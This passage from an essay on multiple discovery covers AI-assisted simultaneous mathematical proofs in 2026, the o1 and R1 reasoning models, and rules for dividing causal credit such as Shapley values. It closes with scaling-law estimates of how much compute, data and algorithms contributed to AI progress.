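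The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted the same formula to a larger collection of 579 multiples in *Multiple discovery and invention* (1979). The best fit was an average of about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery. At that average, 45% of possible discoveries are never made, and removing one discoverer would lose the discovery 45% of the time.

These percentages depend on how long people keep looking, because each man in the model reaches only once. If another thousand men came every year and reached for random places on the tree, 135 of the original apples would be left after two years and about 7 after five. Almost every discovery would then be inevitable, and removing its discoverer would only delay it.

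Another weakness is that the model treats every apple as equally easy to reach. Merton's data include 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts fewer than one, so some discoveries were probably much easier to reach than others. An average over centuries of science is therefore a poor guide to whether somebody else would have invented the transformer. The number of people working on similar designs in 2017 would be a better guide.

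Whitty suggests that researchers have more rivals in a new and growing field because it attracts many able people, who are likely to find the same basic results. When a proof needs elaborate machinery, only a small group can attempt it, and its members tend to coordinate. Tom Fowler's 1998 computer-assisted proof of a conjecture about colouring graphs was of this kind, and Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely. Whitty also saw computerized proof as a threat to simultaneous discovery in general, but in 2026 AI produced several examples of simultaneous discovery.

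### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released another proof about four hours later. AI models found both proofs, and the proof-checking software Lean verified them.

The conjecture is about how hard it is to calculate the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is closely related to the determinant. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the determinant adds certain products of the table's entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For an *n* × *n* table, a computer can find the determinant in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. Both proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent within any such limit.

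The two results differ in strength. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of steps that each one establishes. A fixed power *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals 2<sup>*k* log *n*</sup>, so a step count written as a power of 2 outgrows every fixed power if its exponent grows faster than log *n*. Anthropic's exponent grows like (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> and OpenAI's like (log *n*)<sup>5/4</sup>. Either is enough to settle the conjecture, but Anthropic's bound is stronger for large tables.

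新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an account by a Chinese technology outlet, adds further differences.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Lean proof | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Release on 24 November, Beijing time | 05:43 | 09:30 |
| Date of discovery | Not reported | 6 November, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI's paper also covers methods that only approximate the permanent, however closely, although its Lean proof does not.

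Opinions differ on how similar the arguments are. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes Anthropic's argument, which adapts a tool of Volker Strassen's to split the problem into two cases. A rank argument handles one case, and the other is handled by diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson's first impression was that the two papers look similar, since both use a kind of compression and end with a diagonalization. 新智元 describes the routes as different. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the arguments share some ideas but differ at key steps. This seems the most likely reading, since it fits both the resemblance and the different bounds.

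Anthropic's release is very unlikely to have prompted OpenAI to find its proof, because OpenAI would have had to produce a paper with a different bound and 440,000 lines of Lean in 3 hours and 47 minutes. OpenAI's date of 6 November would rule that out entirely, but the company has offered no evidence for the date. It has left the question of priority to mathematicians.

But Anthropic's release may well have prompted OpenAI to publish that day. If two companies each chose a release time at random within the same 30 days, the chance of the times falling this close together would be only about 1%. Either OpenAI hurried to publish a proof it already had, or something else led both companies to publish at once, and neither possibility makes the proofs less independent.

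If Anthropic had not worked on the problem, OpenAI would almost certainly have settled the conjecture, probably within weeks, but with a weaker bound. Anthropic's proof would have appeared when it did even without OpenAI's. It's less clear what would have happened if OpenAI had never done any mathematics, because Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript. The citation shows that the two efforts were not completely separate, but not that the proof needed the manuscript.

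A month earlier, the same two companies had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a standard logic puzzle. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both companies' models found a faster algorithm on 16 October, and the papers give the same running time. Luck seems a less likely explanation for the matching dates and results than something the companies had in common, such as similar models, the same literature or an interest in the same famous problems.

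Still, we can't conclude that either company could have done everything the other did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced that November, came from Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, and there was no report of a matching proof from OpenAI. Merton would reply that OpenAI might have been close and stopped when it heard the news, but nobody outside the company can tell.

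### When the discoverers share a model and a question

On 23 July 2026 two teams submitted papers on unclonable encryption, which encrypts a message in a quantum state so that nobody who intercepts it can split it into two copies that both become readable once the key is known. Researchers already knew how to do this inefficiently, or efficiently under unproven assumptions. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* describes the new result as an efficient scheme without such assumptions, for a single bit sent once.

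Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, of two University of California campuses, submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, followed 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither team knew about the other until a student who had heard about both proofs put them in touch.

However, the teams had much in common. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Both teams gave it to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both credit the model with the core ideas. But they used it differently. Ragavan had it work for two hours at a time and redirected it between rounds, while Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA to help models propose and criticize solutions.

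In this case the proof needed

(Ananth and Sahai **or** Ragavan) **and** a capable model **and** the question.

If either team had dropped out, the proof would still have appeared that day. But the two successes are no evidence that it would have appeared without the model. Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, which suggests that the model mattered a lot. Still, one failed attempt is weak evidence about what other cryptographers could have done.

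Suppose two teams use the same AI model to work on a problem, and there is a 50% chance that the model is able to solve it. If it is, each team has an 80% chance of getting a proof, and if it isn't, neither team will get one. Before anyone tries, each team therefore has a 40% chance. Once one team succeeds, we know that the model is able to solve the problem, so the other team's chance doubles to 80%. The success is good evidence that other users of the model would succeed too, but it isn't evidence about whether people without the model would.

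The question may have been less essential than the model, because specialists already knew the problem and someone might have given it to the model that summer without the talk. Ananth said that the general mentality now is to try GPT as soon as somebody mentions an open problem. But the talk probably explains why the papers came out on the same day. Ragavan said it took about two weeks to get from the idea to the paper.

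An earlier paper may have been another shared cause. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier in 2026, and the new work added a proof that it was more secure than they had shown. Ananth recognized the scheme only just before posting the new paper. It isn't clear whether the model drew on Broadbent's paper or came up with the scheme by itself. If it drew on the paper, the formula should include Broadbent's group too.

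### Earlier work that every discoverer needed

Earlier research is probably the most common shared cause of multiples. Whitty calls some of this research an "unlocking idea". Around 2003, three teams independently proved the same property of Moufang loops, which are structures similar to mathematical groups. All three proofs depended on Peter Kleidman's 70-page classification from 1987. If any one team had not done the work, the other two proofs would still exist, but without Kleidman's classification none of the three would, unless someone else had supplied it or found another route.

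In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that the earlier human work it rests on had not received proper credit.

We would still have the unclonable encryption proof without one of the teams. But if the committee is right about what OpenAI's proof rests on, that proof would not exist without the earlier work on Yang–Mills theory. The earlier researchers and OpenAI were then both necessary for it, and OpenAI's success is not evidence that it could have succeeded without them. The earlier work may not have been necessary for every possible proof, because a model without it might have found another approach, but nobody has shown that one would have.

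People can easily miss shared causes of this kind because they happened long before the discovery. When two groups publish in the same week, readers tend to notice only those groups and overlook the person whose work, perhaps decades earlier, made both results possible. In September 2026, two AI-assisted teams announced results on the equations of fluid flow within 12 hours of each other. According to Quanta Magazine, both had relied heavily on work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba.

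### Following a known success

These September results also show how one group can influence another without giving it any ideas. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Alpöge of Anthropic had solved several problems closely related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They had help from AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI then announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself, by showing that the flow can become infinitely fast at a point.

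OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had started work after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." In a statement that the programmer and blogger Willison reproduces, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its AI agents had seen the other team's work before its release, and that the two proofs differ significantly. OpenAI could not rule out that anonymized data from the other team's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

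The timing of OpenAI's proof depended on the other team, even if the proof used none of their ideas. The rumour suggested that current models could solve a problem of this kind, which is useful to know when deciding what to attempt. Without Buckmaster and Alpöge, OpenAI might have started months later or worked on something else. OpenAI's success shows that a second group could solve the problem, but not that it would have done so at about the same time without the first.

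The same distinction matters for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and reported that it had taught the model to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also reported that o1 performed better when it spent more time thinking. OpenAI kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 four months later and published its method. R1's scores were similar to o1's on several mathematics and programming tests.

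DeepSeek had to work out much of the method for itself. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. But by then DeepSeek knew that the general approach worked, and roughly how well, so it could commit people and chips to it with much less risk. OpenAI also alleged that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which, if true, would make R1 even less independent.

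As with GPT-3 and its rivals, the four-month gap doesn't show how long the wait would have been without o1. Evidence about that has to come from what DeepSeek was doing before o1 came out in September 2024. In February of that year, DeepSeek published a paper on using reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics, with the same basic algorithm it later used for R1. So it would probably have built a reasoning model eventually without o1, but we can't tell from the paper whether that would have taken a few more months or a few more years.

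## Ways of dividing credit among redundant causes

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently, so mathematicians would still have had it if either man had not. The but-for test therefore gives neither of them any credit, though most people would rather give them half each. Equal shares are an easy answer when the causes are interchangeable, but otherwise we have to decide what the shares should measure, and the proposed rules measure different things.

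### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close a cause came to being decisive. We count the other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause, and take the smallest number that would be enough. If that number is *k*, the cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1)

Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every supporter's vote was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 because her throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown. Billy's is 0 because his rock never hit the bottle.

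In the three-factor example, compute, algorithms and data each raise effective compute tenfold. If the advance needs the full thousandfold rise, each factor is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If it needs a hundredfold rise, each factor becomes decisive once we take away the gain from one of the others, so its responsibility is 1/2. If it needs only a tenfold rise, we have to take away the gains from both of the others, so each factor's responsibility is 1/3.

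These numbers aren't shares, since they add up to 1 in the tenfold row but 1.5 in the hundredfold row and 3 in the thousandfold row. The measure also counts changes regardless of size, so undoing years of growth in compute counts as one change, just as one voter switching sides does. Chockler and Halpern note that they left out intentions and the agent's other options, so a high score doesn't make anyone morally responsible.

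### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley wanted to know how the members of a group should divide what they had earned together. His solution was to imagine them joining one at a time, record how much each one adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. With *n* factors there are *n*! orders. As Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, define it, the value for factor *i* amounts to

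(1/*n*!) × the sum over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of factors that come before *i* in a given order, and *v*(*S*) is the value of the outcome when only those factors are present. For an advance that either happens or doesn't, *v* is 1 or 0, and the Shapley value of *i* is the fraction of orders in which adding *i* makes the advance happen.

Three factors can arrive in six orders. The advance happens when the first factor arrives if it needs a tenfold rise, when the second arrives if it needs a hundredfold rise, and when the third arrives if it needs a thousandfold rise. Each factor takes each position in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3 in every row. Unlike the degree of responsibility, the Shapley value doesn't show whether a factor was dispensable.

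The Shapley value is popular largely because it is the only rule that satisfies four simple requirements, which Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, calls the value axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole outcome.
- **Symmetry:** factors that play identical parts get identical shares.
- **Null player:** a factor that never makes any difference gets nothing.
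- **Additivity:** a factor's share of two outcomes taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

Breaking the invention of calculus into pieces shows why only one rule is left. Newton alone would have produced something worth 1, and so would Leibniz, but together they still produced only 1. We can write this as the sum of three pieces: one worth 1 that needs only Newton, one worth 1 that needs only Leibniz, and one worth −1 that appears when both are present. By the null-player axiom, nobody gets a share of a piece that doesn't involve them. By efficiency and symmetry, the people a piece does involve must split it equally. By additivity, we can add up each person's shares, so Newton gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Any outcome can be broken up in this way, however many factors there are.

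### When one factor does more

Now suppose compute grows a hundredfold, algorithms and data still bring tenfold gains each, and the advance needs a hundredfold rise. Compute alone is enough, and so are algorithms and data together.

| Order of arrival | Total rise after each arrival | Factor that makes the advance happen |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, algorithms, data | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Compute |
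| Compute, data, algorithms | 100, 1,000, 10,000 | Compute |
| Algorithms, compute, data | 10, 1,000, 10,000 | Compute |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 10, 1,000, 10,000 | Compute |
| Algorithms, data, compute | 10, 100, 10,000 | Data |
| Data, algorithms, compute | 10, 100, 10,000 | Algorithms |

The Shapley value is 2/3 for compute and 1/6 for each of the others. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three, since each is one change away from being decisive. Baier, Funke and colleagues point out that this measure does not reflect how many different changes would make a cause decisive. Compute becomes decisive if either algorithms or data fail to improve, but algorithms become decisive only if compute fails to grow.

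Two-thirds is compute's share of the credit only for whether the advance happened. If we instead divide credit for the growth in effective compute, and count that growth in factors of ten, compute supplied two of the four, so its Shapley value is 1/2. If we count the same growth in plain multiples, from 1 to 10,000, its value is about 37%. The history and the formula are the same in all three cases, so anyone who quotes a Shapley value should also give the outcome and its scale.

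The formula also can't distinguish a cause from an idle backup, because it uses only what would have happened with each combination of factors. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) apply it to groups of people who could have prevented an outcome, and they give Suzy and Billy half the responsibility each. They think this is right because if two assassins fire at the same person without knowing about each other, we would blame both, whichever bullet arrived first.

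Giving equal credit to a backup cause that never took effect is a strange way to write the history of an invention, though it is a reasonable view of blame. If one laboratory publishes a method and a capable rival then abandons its own attempt, the rival gets half the credit for a method it never finished. A historian can avoid this by first applying a test that handles preemption, such as the updated Halpern–Pearl definition, and then dividing the credit only among the factors that pass.

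### How much the choice of rule matters

In the calculus example, the piece worth −1 is an interaction, the difference between what the causes did together and the sum of what each would have done alone. The Shapley value splits it equally, but an economist at Stanford has shown that other splits are just as defensible. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, considers two causes, one after the other, and asks which ways of dividing their combined effect deserve to be called causal. Weitze proposes four properties:

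- **Linearity:** credit scales with the outcome, and credit for two outcomes adds up.
- **No credit for no effect:** a cause that could not have affected the outcome gets nothing.
- **No blame for no harm:** a cause never gets negative credit if it always helps, and helps at least as much when the other cause is present.
- **Symmetry of causal changes:** a rule that rewards the first cause for bringing about a helpful second cause must penalize it equally for preventing one.

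Weitze proves that a division has all four properties exactly when it gives each cause all of its direct effect and splits each effect that the two produced jointly between them in any proportion, including giving all of it to one cause. This excludes some common rules, such as the advertising industry's habit of crediting a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if that advertisement had no effect, but it leaves infinitely many others. Requiring equal treatment of the two causes would single out the Shapley value, but Weitze's symmetry property concerns changes to the second cause and doesn't require equal treatment.

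Suppose that more compute alone would raise a model's test score by 30 points, a better algorithm alone would raise it by 20, and the two together would raise it by 60, which includes an interaction of 10 points. Depending on how the interaction is divided, compute's share is between 30 and 40 points and the algorithm's is between 20 and 30. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, giving 35 and 25. Weitze recommends reporting the ranges, which show how much the answer depends on the choice of rule. In applications to two real experiments, the range was wide for a study of how framing affects people and narrow for a study of early-childhood programmes, whose design removed most of the joint effects.

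When two causes are redundant, each one's share of the credit can be anything from none to all. Newton and Leibniz each had a direct effect equal to the whole of calculus, and their interaction was minus the whole of calculus. The range is the same when two causes were both necessary, since neither has any direct effect and the entire outcome is interaction. The theorem covers only two causes, but the same problem arises with three. If we add the factors in one fixed order instead of averaging, a single factor gets all the credit in every row of the three-factor example, and we can choose which factor by changing the order.

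Even people who agree to use the Shapley value can divide credit differently when one factor leads to another. Suppose extra compute alone adds 30 points and a new algorithm adds 20 at any level of compute, but nobody would have found the algorithm without the extra compute. If we keep the algorithm when we imagine removing the extra compute, the Shapley value gives compute 30 points and the algorithm 20. If we remove the algorithm too, compute gets 40 and the algorithm 10. Weitze treats both versions as legitimate, since one can reasonably credit the 20 points to either cause.

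### Contributing to a cause

The philosopher Alex Kaiserman thinks causes can contribute unequally even though causation itself is all or nothing. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, compares this to Alice and Bob joining hands around a tree. Neither surrounded the tree, and it makes no sense to say Alice surrounded it more than Bob did. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributed more to surrounding it.

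Kaiserman starts from the groups of events that were just enough to guarantee the effect, with no member to spare. Each such group is one "causing" of the effect, and an overdetermined effect has several. Within a group, a member's contribution is

P(effect given that member) / the sum of P(effect given each member)

so the members that came closest to guaranteeing the effect alone get the most credit. Suppose a company's committee votes unanimously not to replace some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes and the other three members have one each, so three of the five votes are enough. The chair and any one colleague form a sufficient group, and so do the three colleagues without the chair. If each member had an independent 50% chance of voting this way, the injury had a probability of 87.5% given the chair's vote and 62.5% given a colleague's. The chair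 therefore contributed 58% to each causing that included the chair, and the colleague contributed 42%. In the group without the chair, each colleague contributed a third.

Other measures give different answers for the same vote. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all four members. Braham and van Hees's *Degrees of Causation* bases its measure on the NESS test. In Kaiserman's account, this measure counts how many sufficient groups each vote belongs to, which gives the chair 1/3 and each colleague 2/9. The Shapley value is 1/2 for the chair and 1/6 for each colleague. All these measures give the chair at least as much credit as any colleague, but they differ on how much more.

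The disagreement is greater in the three-factor example. If each factor was equally likely to lead to the advance, the results for any one factor are as follows.

| Rise that the advance needs | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Kaiserman's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1, to one of three causings |
| Hundredfold | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2, to two of three causings |
| Thousandfold | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3, to the only causing |

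As the requirement rises, a factor's degree of responsibility goes up and its contribution on Kaiserman's measure goes down. Neither result is a mistake, because degree of responsibility measures how close the factor came to being necessary, and Kaiserman's measure is of how close it came to being sufficient.

Kaiserman's measure has a further weakness when causes tend to occur together. Suppose three committee members tend to vote yes in summer and a fourth in winter. A yes from one summer member makes it more likely that the other two are also voting yes, so the formula gives that member more credit than the winter member, even though each has one vote. Kaiserman acknowledges this problem, which would be serious for AI. Companies that buy the most chips also tend to hire good researchers and collect good data, so a high chance of success given plenty of compute is partly due to the researchers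 and data.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, conclude that no single quantity should be called the "degree of causation". They imagine that one of them had the idea for their paper, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each matters for something, such as deciding who deserves thanks or who should do the revisions, but calling one of these facts the true measure of causal contribution would add nothing. I think the same is true of AI. Saying that compute would have been enough without the other two causes is more informative, and easier to check, than saying that compute was responsible for two-thirds of the advance.

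### Adding up impact

Some donors need a number anyway to decide where to give. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and work to wherever they do the most good, often estimate their impact with a but-for comparison. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that they should use the Shapley value instead, because but-for comparisons count the same good several times.

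In Sempere's main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each can claim all 15 units because P needs both contributions, so together they claim 30 units when only 15 exist. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each can claim only 10. Donors who want to claim the most credit will therefore choose P, although Q and R together do more good. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so donors who maximize Shapley value will choose Q and R.

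Cost estimates go wrong in the same way. Suppose that saving one life requires four organizations to spend $5,000 each. Each can report that it saves a life for $5,000, but saving another would cost $20,000. Redundant causes produce the opposite error. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, where the first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Under the but-for test, none of them did any harm, while the Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each.

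A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach when people are cooperating. That is too strong, because many other divisions also meet Weitze's conditions. Shapley shares always add up to the total, which a group needs if it wants to divide a fixed prize or publish accounts that don't count anything twice, but that doesn't make them a good guide to action.

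Suppose a foundation can fund either a public dataset worth 30 units, which another foundation has already promised to fund in full, or a smaller project worth 10 units that nobody else will support. It should plainly choose by the but-for comparison, which gives 0 for the dataset and 10 for the smaller project. If we count both foundations as possible funders of the dataset, the Shapley value credits each with 15 units for it. Choosing by that figure would lead the foundation to fund the dataset a second time, which would achieve nothing.

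A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the other foundation has already made its choice, so we should treat its promise as fixed and calculate shares only for people who are still deciding. Sempere notes that with one decision-maker left, the Shapley value equals the but-for impact. This reply works, but the Shapley value is a good guide here only because someone has already worked out what the others will do.

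The case for sharing credit is stronger when the others haven't decided and will respond. If Alice and Bob are both about to fund P, Alice's switch to Q lowers the total from 15 to 10, because Bob's $1,000 is no use to P alone. Her switch raises the total only if Bob then switches to R, which brings it to 20. If Alice uses a but-for comparison that holds Bob's choice fixed, she will stay with P, leaving them both with the worse project. If they can talk, or will face the same choice every year, they would do better to agree on Q and R. Similarly, a foundation that always withdraws when someone else might pay will teach other funders to hold back or to commit early, depending on which of them wants to save money.

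Sempere claims more generally, with an informal proof, that if everyone maximizes their Shapley value per dollar, the group will do as much good as possible. This fails when the projects are redundant. Suppose neither foundation has committed itself, and each can make one grant, either for the dataset or for a different small project worth 10 units. If both fund the dataset, each has a Shapley value of 15. Switching to a small project would reduce that to 10, so neither switches, and together they produce 30 units when they could have produced 40. Under the but-for rule, one of them would switch, because a second grant for the dataset adds nothing. But that rule can leave people stuck with a worse outcome when they need each other's contributions. Weitze advises solving the decision problem directly where possible and keeping attribution for explaining results to other people.

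### Who counts as a factor, and in what order

Even for explaining results, the shares depend on how we group the causes. In the tenfold row, algorithms get a third of the credit. But suppose the algorithmic gain came from two new methods that do the same job, each giving the full tenfold gain, with no benefit from using both. If we count them separately, four sufficient factors get a quarter each, so algorithms get half. In the thousandfold row, we could split the algorithmic gain into a twofold and a fivefold improvement. All four factors are then necessary, and the share for algorithms again rises from a third to a half, although the history is the same.

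Sempere reports the same effect in an example about vaccination. An Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that persuade another 500,000 to get vaccinated. If the government is a single agent, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government consists of ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each. The charity still looks far cheaper than the government, but its cost per vaccination rises more than fivefold because the government is counted as ten agents instead of one.

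When we divide credit among people, there is often a natural unit, such as a person or an organization with its own budget, but algorithms have no such unit. The transformer could be one innovation or a bundle of several, and "data" could mean one factor or thousands of collections. The degree of responsibility also has the weakness of depending on how we count factors, since it falls from 1/3 to 1/4 in the tenfold row when we count four.

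Another objection is that the Shapley value averages over orders that could never have occurred. In the earlier case, compute grew a hundredfold and its Shapley value was 2/3. If nobody could have found the better algorithms without the extra compute, algorithms can't arrive before compute, and only three of the six orders are possible. Compute makes the advance happen in all three, so its share rises from 2/3 to 1.

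Sempere argues that ignoring the actual order is a virtue, because otherwise people could gain credit by choosing when to join. Alice could wait until Bob had paid his half of project P, then pay hers and claim all 15 units. This is a good reason to average over every order when dividing a reward among people who might manoeuvre for it, but not when explaining the history of algorithms, which can't manoeuvre. Weitze allows researchers to give some orders more weight if they have grounds for thinking them more plausible, and an impossible order seems a clear case for a weight of zero.

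The calculation also requires estimates for many combinations of factors that never occurred. Three factors have eight possible combinations, and we have observed only two of them, the starting point with none of the gains and the end point with all of them, so we have to estimate the other six. If we split algorithms more finely to avoid an arbitrary grouping, the number of combinations doubles with every factor we add. Treating Barnett's 36 innovations as separate factors would mean estimating what AI could have done with each of about 69 billion combinations.

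## Statistical estimates of what compute, data and algorithms contributed

Nobody has built a system with GPT-3's size and training data but the algorithms of 2012. Researchers predict how well systems like this would have worked by fitting an equation to results from many AI models of different sizes and dates. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) developed this approach for networks that label pictures, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) extended it to language.

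### A scaling law with a time trend

A scaling law is a formula for how a network's errors shrink as it gets larger and trains on more data. Ho and colleagues took the law behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model and added the date of publication:

*L* = *E* + (*A* / *N*<sup>α<sub>param</sub></sup>) × e<sup>−α<sub>year</sub>(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> + (*B* / *D*<sup>β<sub>data</sub></sup>) × e<sup>−β<sub>year</sub>(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>

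- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data.
- *N* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *D* is the amount of training text.
- *A* and *B* set the size of the two errors, one due to limited model size and the other to limited data.
- α<sub>param</sub> and β<sub>data</sub> give the rate at which those errors shrink as *N* and *D* grow.
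- *Y* is the publication date in years, and *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference date.
- α<sub>year</sub> and β<sub>year</sub> give the rate at which the errors shrink each year if *N* and *D* stay the same.

Compute doesn't appear separately because training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same year shows the effect of scale, and comparing models of similar size from different years shows the effect of time. The equation has no direct measure of algorithms, so the date serves as a proxy for them. The date also captures everything else that improved between 2012 and 2023, apart from the number of parameters and the amount of text.

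The central estimates are 0.036 for β<sub>year</sub> and 0.040 for β<sub>data</sub>. One year of progress therefore cut the data error by as much as multiplying the training text by e<sup>0.036/0.040</sup>, or about 2.5. The same calculation for parameters gives only 1.06. The product of the two factors is about 2.6, so a year of progress had the same effect as using 2.6 times as much compute, and the compute needed for a given loss halved roughly every nine months. Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median from repeatedly resampling their data, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

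The study compared 231 language models on two collections of Wikipedia articles and one older collection of text. It also tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that predicted best gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier equation used compute where this one uses parameters, and it predicted the share of ImageNet pictures that a network labels correctly on its first guess. From 124 networks, they estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

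### Shares of the improvement between two models

Both studies then used their equations to calculate each factor's Shapley value for the improvement from one model to another.

| Comparison | More compute or a larger model | More data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (images) | 35% | – | 65% |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 (images) | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L (images) | 50% | 25% | 25% |
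| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM (language) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 (language) | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 (language) | 49% | 46% | 5% |

Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data across all their pairs of image networks. For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 5–40% to algorithms and 60–95% to scaling, which includes both larger models and more text. For GPT-3, the split is about 19% algorithms and 81% scaling.

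Data gets no credit for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 because the amount of data did not change, even though both networks needed the images. In both fields, algorithms get a smaller share of the credit in later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress, so they think the most likely reason is that spending on compute accelerated.

### Performance or effective compute

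Ho and colleagues also did a simpler calculation that gives algorithms more credit. Extending their trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. These gains are 4.3 and 6 powers of ten, so algorithms supplied 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. That is slightly above the 5–40% range from the Shapley analysis of performance and more than twice the figure for GPT-3.

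Part of the gap may come from the models in the comparison. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in compute around 2018 and 2019, which would raise scaling's share in comparisons that end with GPT-3. The choice of outcome also matters, because effective compute gives equal weight to tenfold gains in data efficiency and parameter efficiency, although they affect performance differently. With the central estimates, a tenfold gain in parameter efficiency removes about 14% of the error due to model size, while the same gain in data efficiency removes only 9% of the error due to limited data. Nearly all the estimated algorithmic progress is in data efficiency, so it looks smaller when we measure performance instead of effective compute.

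Measuring performance on a different scale doesn't always change the estimates much. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis using log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of accuracy, the share credited to algorithms between AlexNet and ResNet-50 stayed at 65%.

More recent calculations on a logarithmic scale also give software (algorithms and data quality together) about half the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates software's share at 46% (range 31–71%) when progress is measured by the length of task that AI agents can complete. The share is 52% with an index that combines many benchmarks, and 40% with Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three calculations use the same growth rate for compute.

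Estimates of why some models are better than others give different shares again. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and nearly half was unexplained. Progress shared by all developers explained only 3–10%, depending on which models the analysis included.

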